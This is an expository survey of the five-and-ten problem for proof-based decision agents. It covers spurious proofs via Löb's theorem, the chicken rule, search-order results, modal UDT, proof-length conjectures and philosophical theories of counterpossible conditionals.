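Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of P a spurious proof. The agent avoids the ten because it can prove that the ten is worth little, and it can prove this only because it avoids the ten. Each step of the proof is valid and its conclusion is true, though the reasoning sounds like a fallacy.

Checking its work does not help the agent. It can also prove "if I take the ten, I get 10", which follows directly from the universe program. This is consistent with "if I take the ten, I get 0", although a person would take the two to be contradictory. Both are material conditionals, and together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. Searching longer does not help either, because the agent will still have the spurious proof it found.

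Experience does not correct the agent's estimate that taking the ten would pay 0. The agent predicts that it will get five dollars for taking the five, and it does. It never takes the ten, so it never sees a payoff that conflicts with its estimate. Doubt about the situation does not always help, either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the same problem within that 95%.

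### A valid proof from a bad adviser

The agent can also receive the spurious proof from someone else, as in Slepnev's earlier *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of theories to which Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching agent belongs. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

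The agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it does something else. It receives a proof and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out what to do itself. This seems a reasonable way to take advice, since the agent trusts only what it has verified.

A first attempt to write down the example fails because the proof would have to contain statements about what the agent does when given that same proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. Slepnev therefore adds a third program, Q, to produce the proof. Let X be the sentence "if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, its payoff is 5, and if it does not, its payoff is at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves X, which it passes to the agent.

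Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. The first half of X is true because the payoff is 5. The second half is true because its "if" part is false, since the agent took action 1. So if X is provable, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

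Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions. Checking each proof protects the agent from false statements, but an adviser can still steer it by choosing which true statements to show it. A badly designed proof search inside the agent could have the same effect by accident.

### Is the material conditional to blame?

The objection that all this shows only that the material conditional is a poor translation of "if I took the ten" is largely right. If an agent doesn't take the ten, the conditional is true whatever its consequent, so it doesn't tell her what would happen if she did. Without step 4 the derivation stops, and a person looking at the universe program from outside can see immediately that the ten pays 10. The formal version is a problem for agents that use this conditional to compare their options, and many possible agents do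 not.

The same failure can occur when the agent uses ordinary conditional expectations instead of the material conditional. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market where simulated traders bet on them. The agent compares its expected payoff given that it takes the five with its expected payoff given that it takes the ten. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the five pays 5 and that the ten pays less. The agent then takes the five, which cancels the trader's bets on the ten because they were conditional on the agent taking it. The trader's bets on the five are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent keeps taking the five and never tests its estimate for the ten.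 Garrabrant's construction shows that some logical inductors would mislead the agent in this way, but not that all of them would.

A replacement conditional should at least be open to such tests. Demski suggests a minimal rule for this in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Write C(A|B) for "if B were true, A would be true". The rule is

C(A|B) and B → A,

so if B is in fact true, A must be true as well. An agent that believes it would get 0 for the ten can then refute this belief by taking the ten and getting 10. The rule is silent, however, about an option that the agent never takes, and there a belief in 0 satisfies it as well as a belief in 10. Demski therefore also wants an account of how an agent would come to hold accurate counterfactual beliefs, which includes giving it reasons to experiment.

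Demski adds that a proof of "B → A" must not be enough to establish C(A|B), because a spurious proof that the ten pays 0 could then still lead the agent to reject the ten. But C(A|B) cannot ignore proofs altogether. Soares and Fallenstein turned to logical implication because it captures the link between an agent and its copies, and the agent also proves "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates" from code. A good replacement would have to keep this conditional and drop "if I take the ten, I get 0", although the agent can prove both. Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled in outline, but had not yet constructed a theory that solves it.

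*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a fix in which the agent considers, for each action, a copy of itself that is identical except that it immediately takes that action at this one decision. The copy that takes the ten gets 10 and the copy that takes the five gets 5, so the agent chooses correctly. Its values also stay the same, since the alteration affects only that decision. But in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player is an unaltered copy of the original program, an agent that imagines an altered version of itself cooperating has no reason to imagine the other player cooperating as well.

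A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* holds that the core of the problem, in any formalism, is what reasoning might lead the agent to take the five in the imagined case where it does. The altered copy avoids this question because it acts without deliberating. If a conditional does include the agent's reasoning, that reasoning must not make the agent value the five more than the ten, or the informal version of the problem returns.

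## How the order of the proof search settles the choice

The agent that takes the five after finding a spurious proof treats the two notes unequally, because it takes the five if its search succeeds and the ten by default. Demski and Garrabrant remove this asymmetry with an agent that accepts any proof about what both notes pay and takes the note the proof favours. This agent's choice depends on which proof it finds first.

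Suppose this agent goes through a list of sentences in order, learns whether Peano arithmetic proves each one, and acts on the first that has a proof. If the list begins with "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 10", the agent takes the ten, since this sentence follows from the universe program. If the list begins with "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0", the agent takes the five, by the same argument from Löb's theorem as before. If the list begins with "if I take the five, I get 0, and if I take the ten, I get 10", the agent takes the ten, but the proof is as spurious as the one that led it to take the five.

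A natural remedy is to look for short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this leads the agent to take the ten in the original problem, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But suppose the universe program is replaced with one that computes the same payoffs in a more complicated way. A proof of the correct payoffs must now follow that calculation, while a spurious proof about the ten only has to show that the agent does not take it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that spurious proofs hardly lengthen as the universe becomes harder to predict, and that the shortest proof will eventually be spurious.

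### Predicting the choice from the search order

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out what a similar agent does under every order of search. For each act in turn, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first payoff *u* for which Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this act, I get *u*". It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

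The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a given program ever stops. It uses the oracle only to learn whether a proof exists, so it never searches for a proof that doesn't exist. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the payoff depends only on the act and that arithmetic proves the true payoff of every act.

The order matters because the Löb argument needs a step from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on it". This step cannot always be valid, because the same argument would then prove both that the agent takes the five and that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. For the step to be valid, the agent must know, for example, that it would find a proof that the ten pays 0 before any proof that the ten pays something else. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

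The agent could avoid the danger by proving statements about an arbitrary program in its position, such as "any program that takes the ten gets 10". Benson-Tilsen grants that this would evaluate both notes correctly. But the aim was to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction, and such agents have to reason about what their own output implies.

For each act, the agent records either the true payoff or the payoff it tries first. If it recorded some other payoff, arithmetic would prove both that payoff and the true one, and therefore that the agent does not take the act. Because the statements linking the act to its payoffs are material conditionals, arithmetic would then prove all of them, including the one the agent tries first, so the agent would have stopped there.

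Benson-Tilsen uses this to predict the choice. Here, one act dominates another if its true payoff and the payoff the agent tries first for it are both higher than the payoff the agent tries first for the other act. The agent takes the act that dominates every act with a higher true payoff and is not dominated by any act with a lower true payoff. There is always exactly one such act. With two notes, the agent takes the five if it dominates the ten, and otherwise takes the ten.

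Suppose the first value the agent tries is 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0". The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. So if there were a proof that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would not take it. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent takes the five.

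Now suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the ten pays 10. If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record a payoff of 10 for taking the ten and take it, so the Löb argument fails. The agent records the true payoff of 10 and takes the ten.

With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

| Payoff tried first for the ten | Payoff tried first for the five | Choice if ties go to the ten | Choice if ties go to the five |
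|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The ten | The five |
| 0 | 5 or 10 | The five | The five |
| 5 | 0 | The ten | The ten |
| 5 | 5 or 10 | The ten | The five |
| 10 | Any | The ten | The ten |

Starting from 0 for both notes leaves the choice to the tie-breaking rule, even though it sounds even-handed. The agent prefers more money in every row.

### The chicken rule

The chicken rule is older than Benson-Tilsen's theorem. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents an agent that uses it, and credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. Nesov had put the rule this way: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent follows three steps:

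1. If arithmetic proves that I do not take some act, I take that act at once.
2. For each act, I find a payoff that arithmetic proves I would get by taking it. If some act has no such payoff, I give up.
3. I take the act with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In the case of the two notes, arithmetic proves from the universe program that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. Suppose it also proved that the ten pays 0. Since the agent cannot get both 10 and 0, arithmetic would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take it by step 1, so arithmetic would have proved something false. This cannot happen if arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Arithmetic therefore proves only one payoff for each note, and the agent takes the ten in step 3.

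A sound agent never carries out step 1, because the step applies only when arithmetic has proved a falsehood about the agent. The step still breaks the Löb argument. Without it, a proof that the agent does not take the ten could help to make its own conclusion true, but the step would make the agent respond to such a proof by taking the ten.

Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that the agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Arithmetic proves from the code of the universe that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and the chicken rule excludes any other provable payoff. But the full argument relies on the soundness of arithmetic, which arithmetic itself cannot prove. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires a stronger system than the one the agent reasons with, such as standard set theory.

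*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof can go through something correlated with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and its brain scans show that it will picture a five. If it chose the ten, it would have pictured a ten, which contradicts the scans, and a contradiction implies any payoff for the ten. The post holds that the chicken rule does not prevent this, because no one has proved anything directly about the choice. But if arithmetic proves that the agent pictures only a five and that it would picture a ten before choosing the ten, it also proves that the agent does not choose the ten. An agent with an oracle would find this out in step 1. The objection does apply to an agent with a limited search, which might prove the false payoff before it proves that it does not choose the ten.

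### What the rule does for the agent's values

An agent's utility function and its rule for choosing are part of its code, so an agent without the chicken rule might prove that it takes whatever pays more, that the ten pays more, and therefore that it does not take the five. It could then prove that anything at all would follow from taking the five, including that five dollars was worth more to it than ten. With the chicken rule, arithmetic cannot prove that the agent will not take the five, so the agent can suppose that it does without contradicting anything that arithmetic proves about its values.

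This independence is limited. The agent's values still determine what it does, and "this program returns 'five'" is still mathematically false, even though the system the agent reasons with cannot prove it false. A commenter on Slepnev's post at first thought the rule might solve a long-standing problem, since it yields a consistent theory of what would follow from each act. The commenter then found the construction less interesting, because one could get a similar result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose behavior cannot be worked out in arithmetic. That would first require finding every copy of the agent in the world, which was already the hard part of the problem.

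### Why the agent needs the rule

Benson-Tilsen shows that only one kind of search order guarantees the best available payoff. For every act, the agent must first try a payoff at least as high as any that is possible, or a symbol for infinity that ranks above every number. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if arithmetic proved that the agent does not take an act, it would record the highest possible value for that act.

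Other orders can succeed in some universes. An agent that tries 10 first for the ten and 0 first for the five takes the ten, as the table shows. But if we swapped the payoffs, so that taking the five paid 10 and taking the ten paid 5, the same agent would still take the ten.

Benson-Tilsen later replaced this theorem with a more general argument, which made the paper obsolete. The agent still learns about the universe only through provable conditionals of the form "if I take this act, I get this payoff", but it may use any rule to turn them into a choice, as long as the rule always returns an act. One can predict its choice as follows:

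1. Pretend that arithmetic proves every payoff for every act, and work out which act the agent would take.
2. Replace the pretended payoffs for that act with its true payoff, and work out again which act the agent would take.
3. Continue in this way until the agent returns to an act it has already chosen. This is the act it really takes.

When every payoff is provable, the agent that tries 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten records 5 and 0 and takes the five. After we correct the entry for the five, the agent records the same numbers and takes the five again, so the procedure ends. The calculation never uses the true payoff of the ten, so the agent would still take the five if the ten paid a million.

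An agent with the chicken rule behaves differently. Suppose it checks the five first in step 1. When every payoff is provable, arithmetic also proves that the agent does not take the five, so under the rule it takes the five. After we correct that entry, the rule applies to the ten, so the agent takes the ten. After we also correct the entry for the ten, the agent compares 5 with 10 and still takes the ten.

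The difference between these two agents generalizes. If an agent settles on an act before the procedure has reached all the others, we can raise the payoff of an act it has not reached without changing its choice. An agent that does best in every simple universe must therefore go through every act before choosing, which means that it takes any act that arithmetic proves it does not take. The argument assumes that arithmetic proves the true payoff of every act. This assumption often fails when the universe contains another agent with an oracle, because arithmetic may be unable to prove what that agent will do.

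Benson-Tilsen is still not wholly satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Such an agent could immediately take any act it assigns probability 0, but in one framework for probabilities over logical statements, this may only make the act's probability infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen takes the theorem as slight evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge, and sees this as a reason to study agents that do not know them all.

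### Models in which false things are provable

The chicken rule lets the agent suppose that it takes the five, but doesn't determine what would be different if it did. A model of Peano arithmetic is any structure in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers form one model. Non-standard models also contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. Because we code proofs as numbers, one of these extra numbers can count as a proof in its model even though no such proof exists.

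If arithmetic cannot refute a sentence, the sentence is true in some model. Arithmetic cannot refute that our agent takes the five, so the agent takes it in some non-standard model. Its utility function, its code and the payoffs of the notes are the same there. That model contains a "proof" that the agent does not take the five, so by step 1 the agent takes it. When the agent supposes that it chooses differently, it holds its values fixed by supposing that arithmetic proves something false.

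This does no harm when the payoffs don't depend on what arithmetic proves, but in a variant of the problem they do. The five pays 5, and the ten pays 10 unless arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the ten, in which case it pays 0. If arithmetic is sound, an agent that took the ten would get 10, because arithmetic would not have proved that it doesn't. But in every model where an agent with the chicken rule takes the ten, it does so because of a supposed proof that it does not, so it gets 0. The agent can use Löb's theorem to prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", so it takes the five.

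The agent proves exactly one payoff for each note and takes the better one, so it has no sign that it has made a mistake. It also doesn't use a proof that it will not take the ten, which the chicken rule was meant to exclude. It works out how it could have come to take the ten and treats the answer as a consequence of taking it. The person reasons in the same way when she infers that five dollars must be worth more to her, although she changes her values and the program changes what is provable.

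Non-standard models also cause difficulties between copies. Two agents with the chicken rule might face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, identical except for the order in which they check their acts in step 1. In some non-standard models every sentence has a "proof", so each agent takes whichever act it checks first, and one may cooperate while the other defects. Arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the two agents act alike, even though neither will ever actually take an act because of step 1. This can be enough to keep them from cooperating.

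### Agents without a separate chicken rule

cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, restates the theory in provability logic, which studies the provability symbol □ without the other details of arithmetic. cousin_it is the name under which Slepnev posts. In the simplest case, let A mean that the agent acts and let O be the outcome it wants. The agent acts if and only if it can prove that acting leads to O:

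A ↔ □(A → O)

If O is the same as A, then A → O is trivially provable and the agent acts. If O is "the agent does not act", the formula reduces to A ↔ □(not A). The agent would then act only if there were a proof that it does not act, which is impossible if arithmetic is sound, so it does not act. In both cases the agent gets the outcome it wants.

When there are more acts and payoffs, the agent starts with the best payoff and checks each act in turn for a proof that it leads to that payoff. It takes the first act for which it finds one. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best payoff, and if it never finds a proof for any payoff, it takes a default act.

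This agent needs no separate chicken rule, because the order of its proof search has almost the same effect. If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best payoff. The agent would then take that act, unless it had already found another act that provably leads to the best payoff. This agent also fails in the variant where the payoff of the ten depends on provability.

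Some spurious proofs remain here, but they are harmless. Suppose the agent checks the ten before the five, perhaps because its list is in lexicographic order. It proves that the ten pays 10 and takes it. The search is short enough to check in arithmetic, so there is a proof that the agent does not take the five, and therefore a spurious proof of "if I take the five, I get 10". But the agent already has the best possible payoff. If the agent checked the five first, the same spurious proof would lead it to take the five. It would then get only 5, making the proved statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof. In general, this kind of agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs, so spurious proofs don't lower its payoff.

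*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that looks for lower limits on payoffs instead of exact payoffs. It searches for proofs of "if I take this act, I get at least *u*" and, when time runs out, takes the act with the highest *u*. A spurious proof that the ten pays at least 0 does no harm, because the agent will also prove that it pays at least 10. The agent would take the five only if it proved that the five pays at least 10, but acting on that proof would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore takes the ten if it has enough time.

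The time limit is arbitrary, but removing it causes another problem. Suppose the agent considers every proof and reports an error if there is no highest *u*. If arithmetic proved that the agent reports an error, it would also prove that the agent takes neither note, and hence that each note pays at least any given amount. There would then be no highest *u*, and the agent would report an error. It follows by Löb's theorem that the agent does report an error.

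### Do shorter proofs mark genuine consequences?

All these agents avoid some bad proofs, but none has a general way to tell bad proofs from good ones. Readers of Slepnev's post suggested that a conditional might be spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

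Scott Garrabrant later put forward an informal conjecture from a MIRI workshop on decision theory. Suppose the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B". According to the conjecture, B would then be true if A were true. Most participants expected the conjecture to be false but could not at first find a good counterexample. Garrabrant left "much shorter" undefined so that a single pair of sentences could serve as a counterexample. He also left the proof system unspecified so that nobody could refute the conjecture merely because one system lacks a short proof that a stronger system has.

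The conjecture gives the right answer for the original two notes, where the honest proof is short. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes another universe and agent for which it fails:

```
universe():
    if agent() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:                          return 0
    otherwise:  return 5

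agent():
    if Peano arithmetic proves
        "agent() = 1 → universe() = 10":  return 1
    otherwise:  return 2
```

Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, it seems clear that the agent would get 10 if it took act 1. But arithmetic proves that it would get 0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes act 1 and does not get 0.
2. Arithmetic is then consistent, because the universe would otherwise return 0.
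3. The agent takes act 1 only if its search succeeds, so arithmetic proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 10".
4. Arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded. It therefore proves that the agent takes act 1, and so that it gets 10.
5. Arithmetic is thus consistent and proves everything supposed in step 1. Adding that supposition to arithmetic would therefore not lead to a contradiction.
6. Arithmetic together with the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.
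7. The supposition therefore contradicts arithmetic. So arithmetic proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0.

Arithmetic does not prove the opposite, because in a non-standard model where arithmetic counts as inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds trivially, and the agent takes act 1 and gets 0. So there is a proof that act 1 leads to 0 and no proof that it leads to anything else. By the conjecture, if the agent had taken act 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

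The conjecture compares the lengths of two proofs, but here one of them does not exist, so the post limits the length of the proofs the agent considers. The proof that act 1 leads to 0 remains short, growing only with the logarithm of the limit. Arithmetic can now also prove that act 1 leads to 10, through a proof that traces the agent's whole search and shows that it takes act 2, but every proof that act 1 leads to 10 is longer than the limit. If there were a shorter one, the agent would find it and take act 1, and arithmetic would prove that the agent gets 10 and hence that arithmetic is consistent.

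*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed as premises. In the counterexample, one assumes both that the agent takes act 1 and that arithmetic is consistent. These premises contradict each other, so they prove everything, but some conclusions need longer proofs than others. The payoff of 10 follows directly from the universe program, while a proof of 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. The revised conjecture therefore gives the right answer here, but it too has a counterexample, according to a note at the top of the post.

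The counterexample post argues against one defense of the original conjecture, which is that an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic does not know that arithmetic is consistent, so it may treat that consistency as depending on its choice. The post points to step 3, which infers from the agent's act that the search that produced it succeeded. This inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of cutting an act off from its causes, as one does in a causal model.

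## What a conditional with an impossible antecedent can mean

Philosophers of language have asked when a conditional with an impossible antecedent (its "if" part) is true. They call such conditionals counterpossibles, and counterlogicals are one kind.

### Why the standard account makes them all true

Philosophers call complete possible situations "possible worlds", and call the ones most like the actual world the closest. Which similarities count depends on the conversation. Stalnaker and Lewis's account makes every counterpossible, including every counterlogical, true because no possible world fits its antecedent. Conditionals that are true only for this reason are vacuously true, and people who accept this result for all counterpossibles are vacuists.

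Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that the result does not depend on how we measure closeness:

1. Suppose that the truth of the conditional depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds in either case. All counterpossibles are then alike in everything that matters, so they are all true or all false.
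3. "If A were true, A would be true" should hold for every A, even an impossible one.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

Lewis had a shorter argument that every conditional with a logically impossible antecedent is true. A conditional ought to be true when its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a contradiction logically implies everything. On Williamson's reading, the argument needs only step 3 and the principle that we may draw logical conclusions inside a supposition. People rely on that principle whenever they think a supposition through. Williamson finds it hard to believe that the conditional they use obeys the principle except in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible.

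Many counterpossibles nevertheless seem false. In an example from Daniel Nolan, it seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Vacuism makes both conditionals true because squaring the circle is impossible. Williamson compares them to "every golden mountain is a valley", which also sounds false, although modern logic counts it as true because there are no golden mountains. He thinks we may have to override our first reaction to counterpossibles too.

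The rival accounts matter more for a program that has to compare two notes, because they are attempts to specify which payoff goes with an impossible choice.

### Three worlds in which the program takes the five

There are at least three situations one might imagine on hearing "if this program had taken the five":

| Imagined world | What is different | Is it possible? | Better note, by the values the program has there |
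|---|---|---|---|
| The program miscalculates | Only the result: the same program, values and notes yield "five" | No | The ten |
| The program has other values | It ranks five dollars above ten | Yes | The five |
| The notes are worth other sums | The five-dollar note is worth more than the ten-dollar note, and the program knows it | Yes | The five |

In the first world, the program itself returns a different result. This differs from a world where a cosmic ray makes the machine output the wrong answer, because that machine has failed to run the program.

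So far, the utility function has assigned the numbers 5 and 10 to the notes themselves. In that case, only the first world meets the independence requirement. In the other two, the program takes the five only because those numbers have changed. If the function instead assigns numbers to amounts of money, the third world keeps the values and changes the situation, like the woman on the roof who imagines a net. The third world then technically meets the requirement, but the advice is just as bad.

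The standard account cannot use any of the three worlds if we state the antecedent in full, as "this program, run on this utility function and this description, returned 'five'". The first is impossible, and in the other two the program runs on a different input. If we shorten the antecedent to "I take the five", the account can use the second and third worlds, but still not the first.

### Impossible worlds

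In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend the view that some counterpossibles are false. They keep the outline of the standard account but add impossible worlds. In a possible world, "A and C" is true exactly when both A and C are, and the other logical words behave as usual. For an impossible world, one just lists the sentences that are true there, and the list may contain a sentence without what follows from it. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in every world that its antecedent selects, whether or not that world is possible. The claim that the sick children would have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle is then false, because in some of the selected worlds they never hear of it.

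Berto and colleagues add two constraints. The antecedent must be true in every world selected for it, and if it is true in the actual world, the actual world must be one of those selected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, the second constraint, weak centering, corresponds to the rule that "if A were true, C would be true" and A together imply C. Demski proposed this as a minimal rule so that an agent could test its beliefs by acting on them.

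The account gives up the principle that we may always draw logical conclusions inside a supposition. Berto and colleagues consider this an advantage, because under that principle any contradiction would counterfactually imply any other. For example, it would follow that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining.

They also let a conditional change its truth value when we swap two names for the same thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus. On their view, "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is true, but "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" is false. Williamson objects that counterfactuals are normally about things and not our names for them, so a rocket that would have hit Hesperus would have hit Phosphorus. Neither side discusses programs, but the dispute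 matters to an agent with copies. "The agent's output" and "the copy's output" stand for the same answer, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma we want the second to change when we suppose a change in the first. If we cannot swap the two descriptions inside an impossible supposition, we have to add the link between the copies separately.

### What mathematicians hold fixed

Vacuism implies that the conditional "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true. Critics point out that Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional and observing that 2 + 2 is not 5. Williamson replies that a step in a proof has to be established, not merely true. This seems right, so the example does not refute vacuism.

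Williamson's mathematical example is the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were a largest prime *p*, then the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*, plus 1, would be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than *p*. Mathematicians accept both conditionals on the way to the contradiction. But if there were a largest prime, the numbers would be very different, and Williamson asks what entitles an opponent of vacuism to keep using ordinary facts about multiplication.

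Berto and colleagues answer that the context determines what we hold fixed. In a proof, people hold fixed what they know about sums and products, so both conditionals are true. In a discussion of whether there are only finitely many numbers, it can be right to say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime, because we would not hold fixed that every number has a successor.

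Berto and colleagues give the same answer to a dispute over another of Nolan's examples. Someone asked for 5 + 7 has answered 11, and it seems that this answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson argues that the opposite conclusion has equally good support. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and subtracting 1 from both sides eleven more times would make 0 equal 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument relies on more facts than its rival. The argument that the answer was wrong relies only on what the question and answer were and on 11 not being 13. Williamson's also relies on the ordinary rules of subtraction, which we have little reason to keep once we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13.

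A similar argument applies to the program that miscalculates. Its code makes its output equal to 10. If we suppose that its output is 5 and still hold fixed everything the code computes, then 5 equals 10, and the five-dollar note is as valuable as the ten even though the utility function is unchanged. To keep the notes worth 5 and 10, we have to give up some step of the program's calculation and keep the rest of arithmetic.

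There is an impossible world in which the program returns "five" and gets five dollars, and another in which it returns "five" and gets a million. The account of Berto and colleagues can represent the supposition the agent needs, but the agent still needs a reason to treat the first world as closer.

### Ranking every possible world first

Many who use impossible worlds accept the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which says that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. An antecedent that is true in at least one possible world therefore selects only possible worlds. Berto and colleagues find this natural because, if something could have happened, a world like ours except that it did happen should be possible. The condition also restores the usual logic of counterfactuals whenever the antecedent is possible, including the swap of names in the rocket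 example. Kocurek and Jerzak do not impose the condition, and they report that even opponents of vacuism disagree about it.

Berto and colleagues do not apply the condition to an agent's choices, but its consequence for the two notes is easy to derive:

1. "I take the five" is true in some possible worlds, such as those where I have other values or the notes are worth other sums.
2. By the condition, it therefore selects only possible worlds.
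3. The world where my program miscalculates is impossible.
4. So "I take the five" never selects that world.

The condition therefore favours the second and third worlds over the first. It also allows a world where the machine malfunctions and gives the wrong answer while the agent's values stay the same, but it does not rank a malfunction above a change of values. If the agent takes "I take the five" to mean that its program, whichever it is, ran properly and returned "five", that reading rules out a malfunction. An agent that reads the supposition this way and follows the condition will reason like the person who concludes that five dollars must be worth more to her.

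One way to avoid this is to add detail to the antecedent until no possible world fits it, as in "this very program, with these values and this description of the notes, returned 'five'". The condition then no longer applies, and the context can select the world where the program miscalculates. But the agent has then stipulated the independence requirement as part of the supposition. The alternative is to reject the condition and let some impossible worlds be closer than some possible ones.

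### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak think that a counterlogical asks us to imagine a different use of words. They compare it to the sentence "if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too". In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to require that a planet be much more massive than anything else in its orbit. If we keep that definition and imagine a change in Pluto's orbit, the sentence is false, because Ceres and Eris still don't meet the definition. The sentence is true if we instead imagine a looser definition and leave the solar system as it is. They call the sentence a counterconventional when we read it in this second way.

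Kocurek and Jerzak argue that counterlogicals are informative only when read as counterconventionals, conditionals about what would be true if our words had different meanings. Most people would deny that if the sentence "this sentence is not true" were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese. But if we add to the antecedent that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, on which a contradiction implies everything, the denial looks like a failure to understand classical logic. W. V. Quine had complained that people who deny a law of logic only change the subject. Kocurek and Jerzak accept that the meanings change, but think this is what makes the conditional informative. If the words keep their meanings, the counterlogical is vacuously true, as Lewis said.

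In Kocurek and Jerzak's formal theory, a sentence is true or false at a pair consisting of a possible world and an interpretation of the words. To evaluate a counterfactual, we look at the closest pairs at which its antecedent is true, which may differ from the starting pair in the world, the interpretation or both. The theory needs no impossible worlds. The meaning of a complex sentence still depends on the meanings of its parts, whereas an impossible world can be an arbitrary list of sentences. Kocurek and Jerzak nevertheless prove that their theory and the impossible-worlds account validate the same inferences for a simple language with "if", "not", "and" and words for possibility.

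They are confident about logic, and only suggest that mathematical examples may work in the same way. If we extend the idea to "this program returned 'five'", we find that the three candidate worlds come back as three changes of meaning:

- "This program" could refer to a different program, such as one with other values.
- "Five" could mean ten. The sentence then describes what actually happens, and "five dollars" is worth ten.
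- "Returned" could stand for a slightly different way of running programs, one that reports the action with the lower score. The program, its values and the notes are then as they were.

Only the third change gives the agent what it needs. The independence requirement therefore becomes a rule about which words may change their meaning, and Kocurek and Jerzak's theory does not supply such a rule. Changing what a word means also does not give anyone money, so to learn what it would get, the agent must imagine a world where it holds the five-dollar note. The theory permits this because a counterfactual can change the world and the interpretation together.

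### Agents that know their own procedure

Kocurek applies these ideas to functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that its decision procedure gives one output or another. Kocurek argues that this requires impossible suppositions only under a strong assumption, and that even then we can make sense of them, though the best way to do so is still an open question.

The assumption is called Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ be whichever function she would be using in the imagined case. Writing ‖ for "on the supposition that", the assumption is

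P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends *a*) = 1.

In words, whatever recommendation she supposes her procedure to make, she stays certain that the procedure is δ, the function she actually uses. If *a* is an option that δ does not recommend, she must therefore imagine δ giving a different output, even though there are possible worlds where she uses another function. Kocurek notes that this violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. It is the second way of avoiding that condition's bad advice, because she imagines that her program miscalculates rather than that she has a different program.

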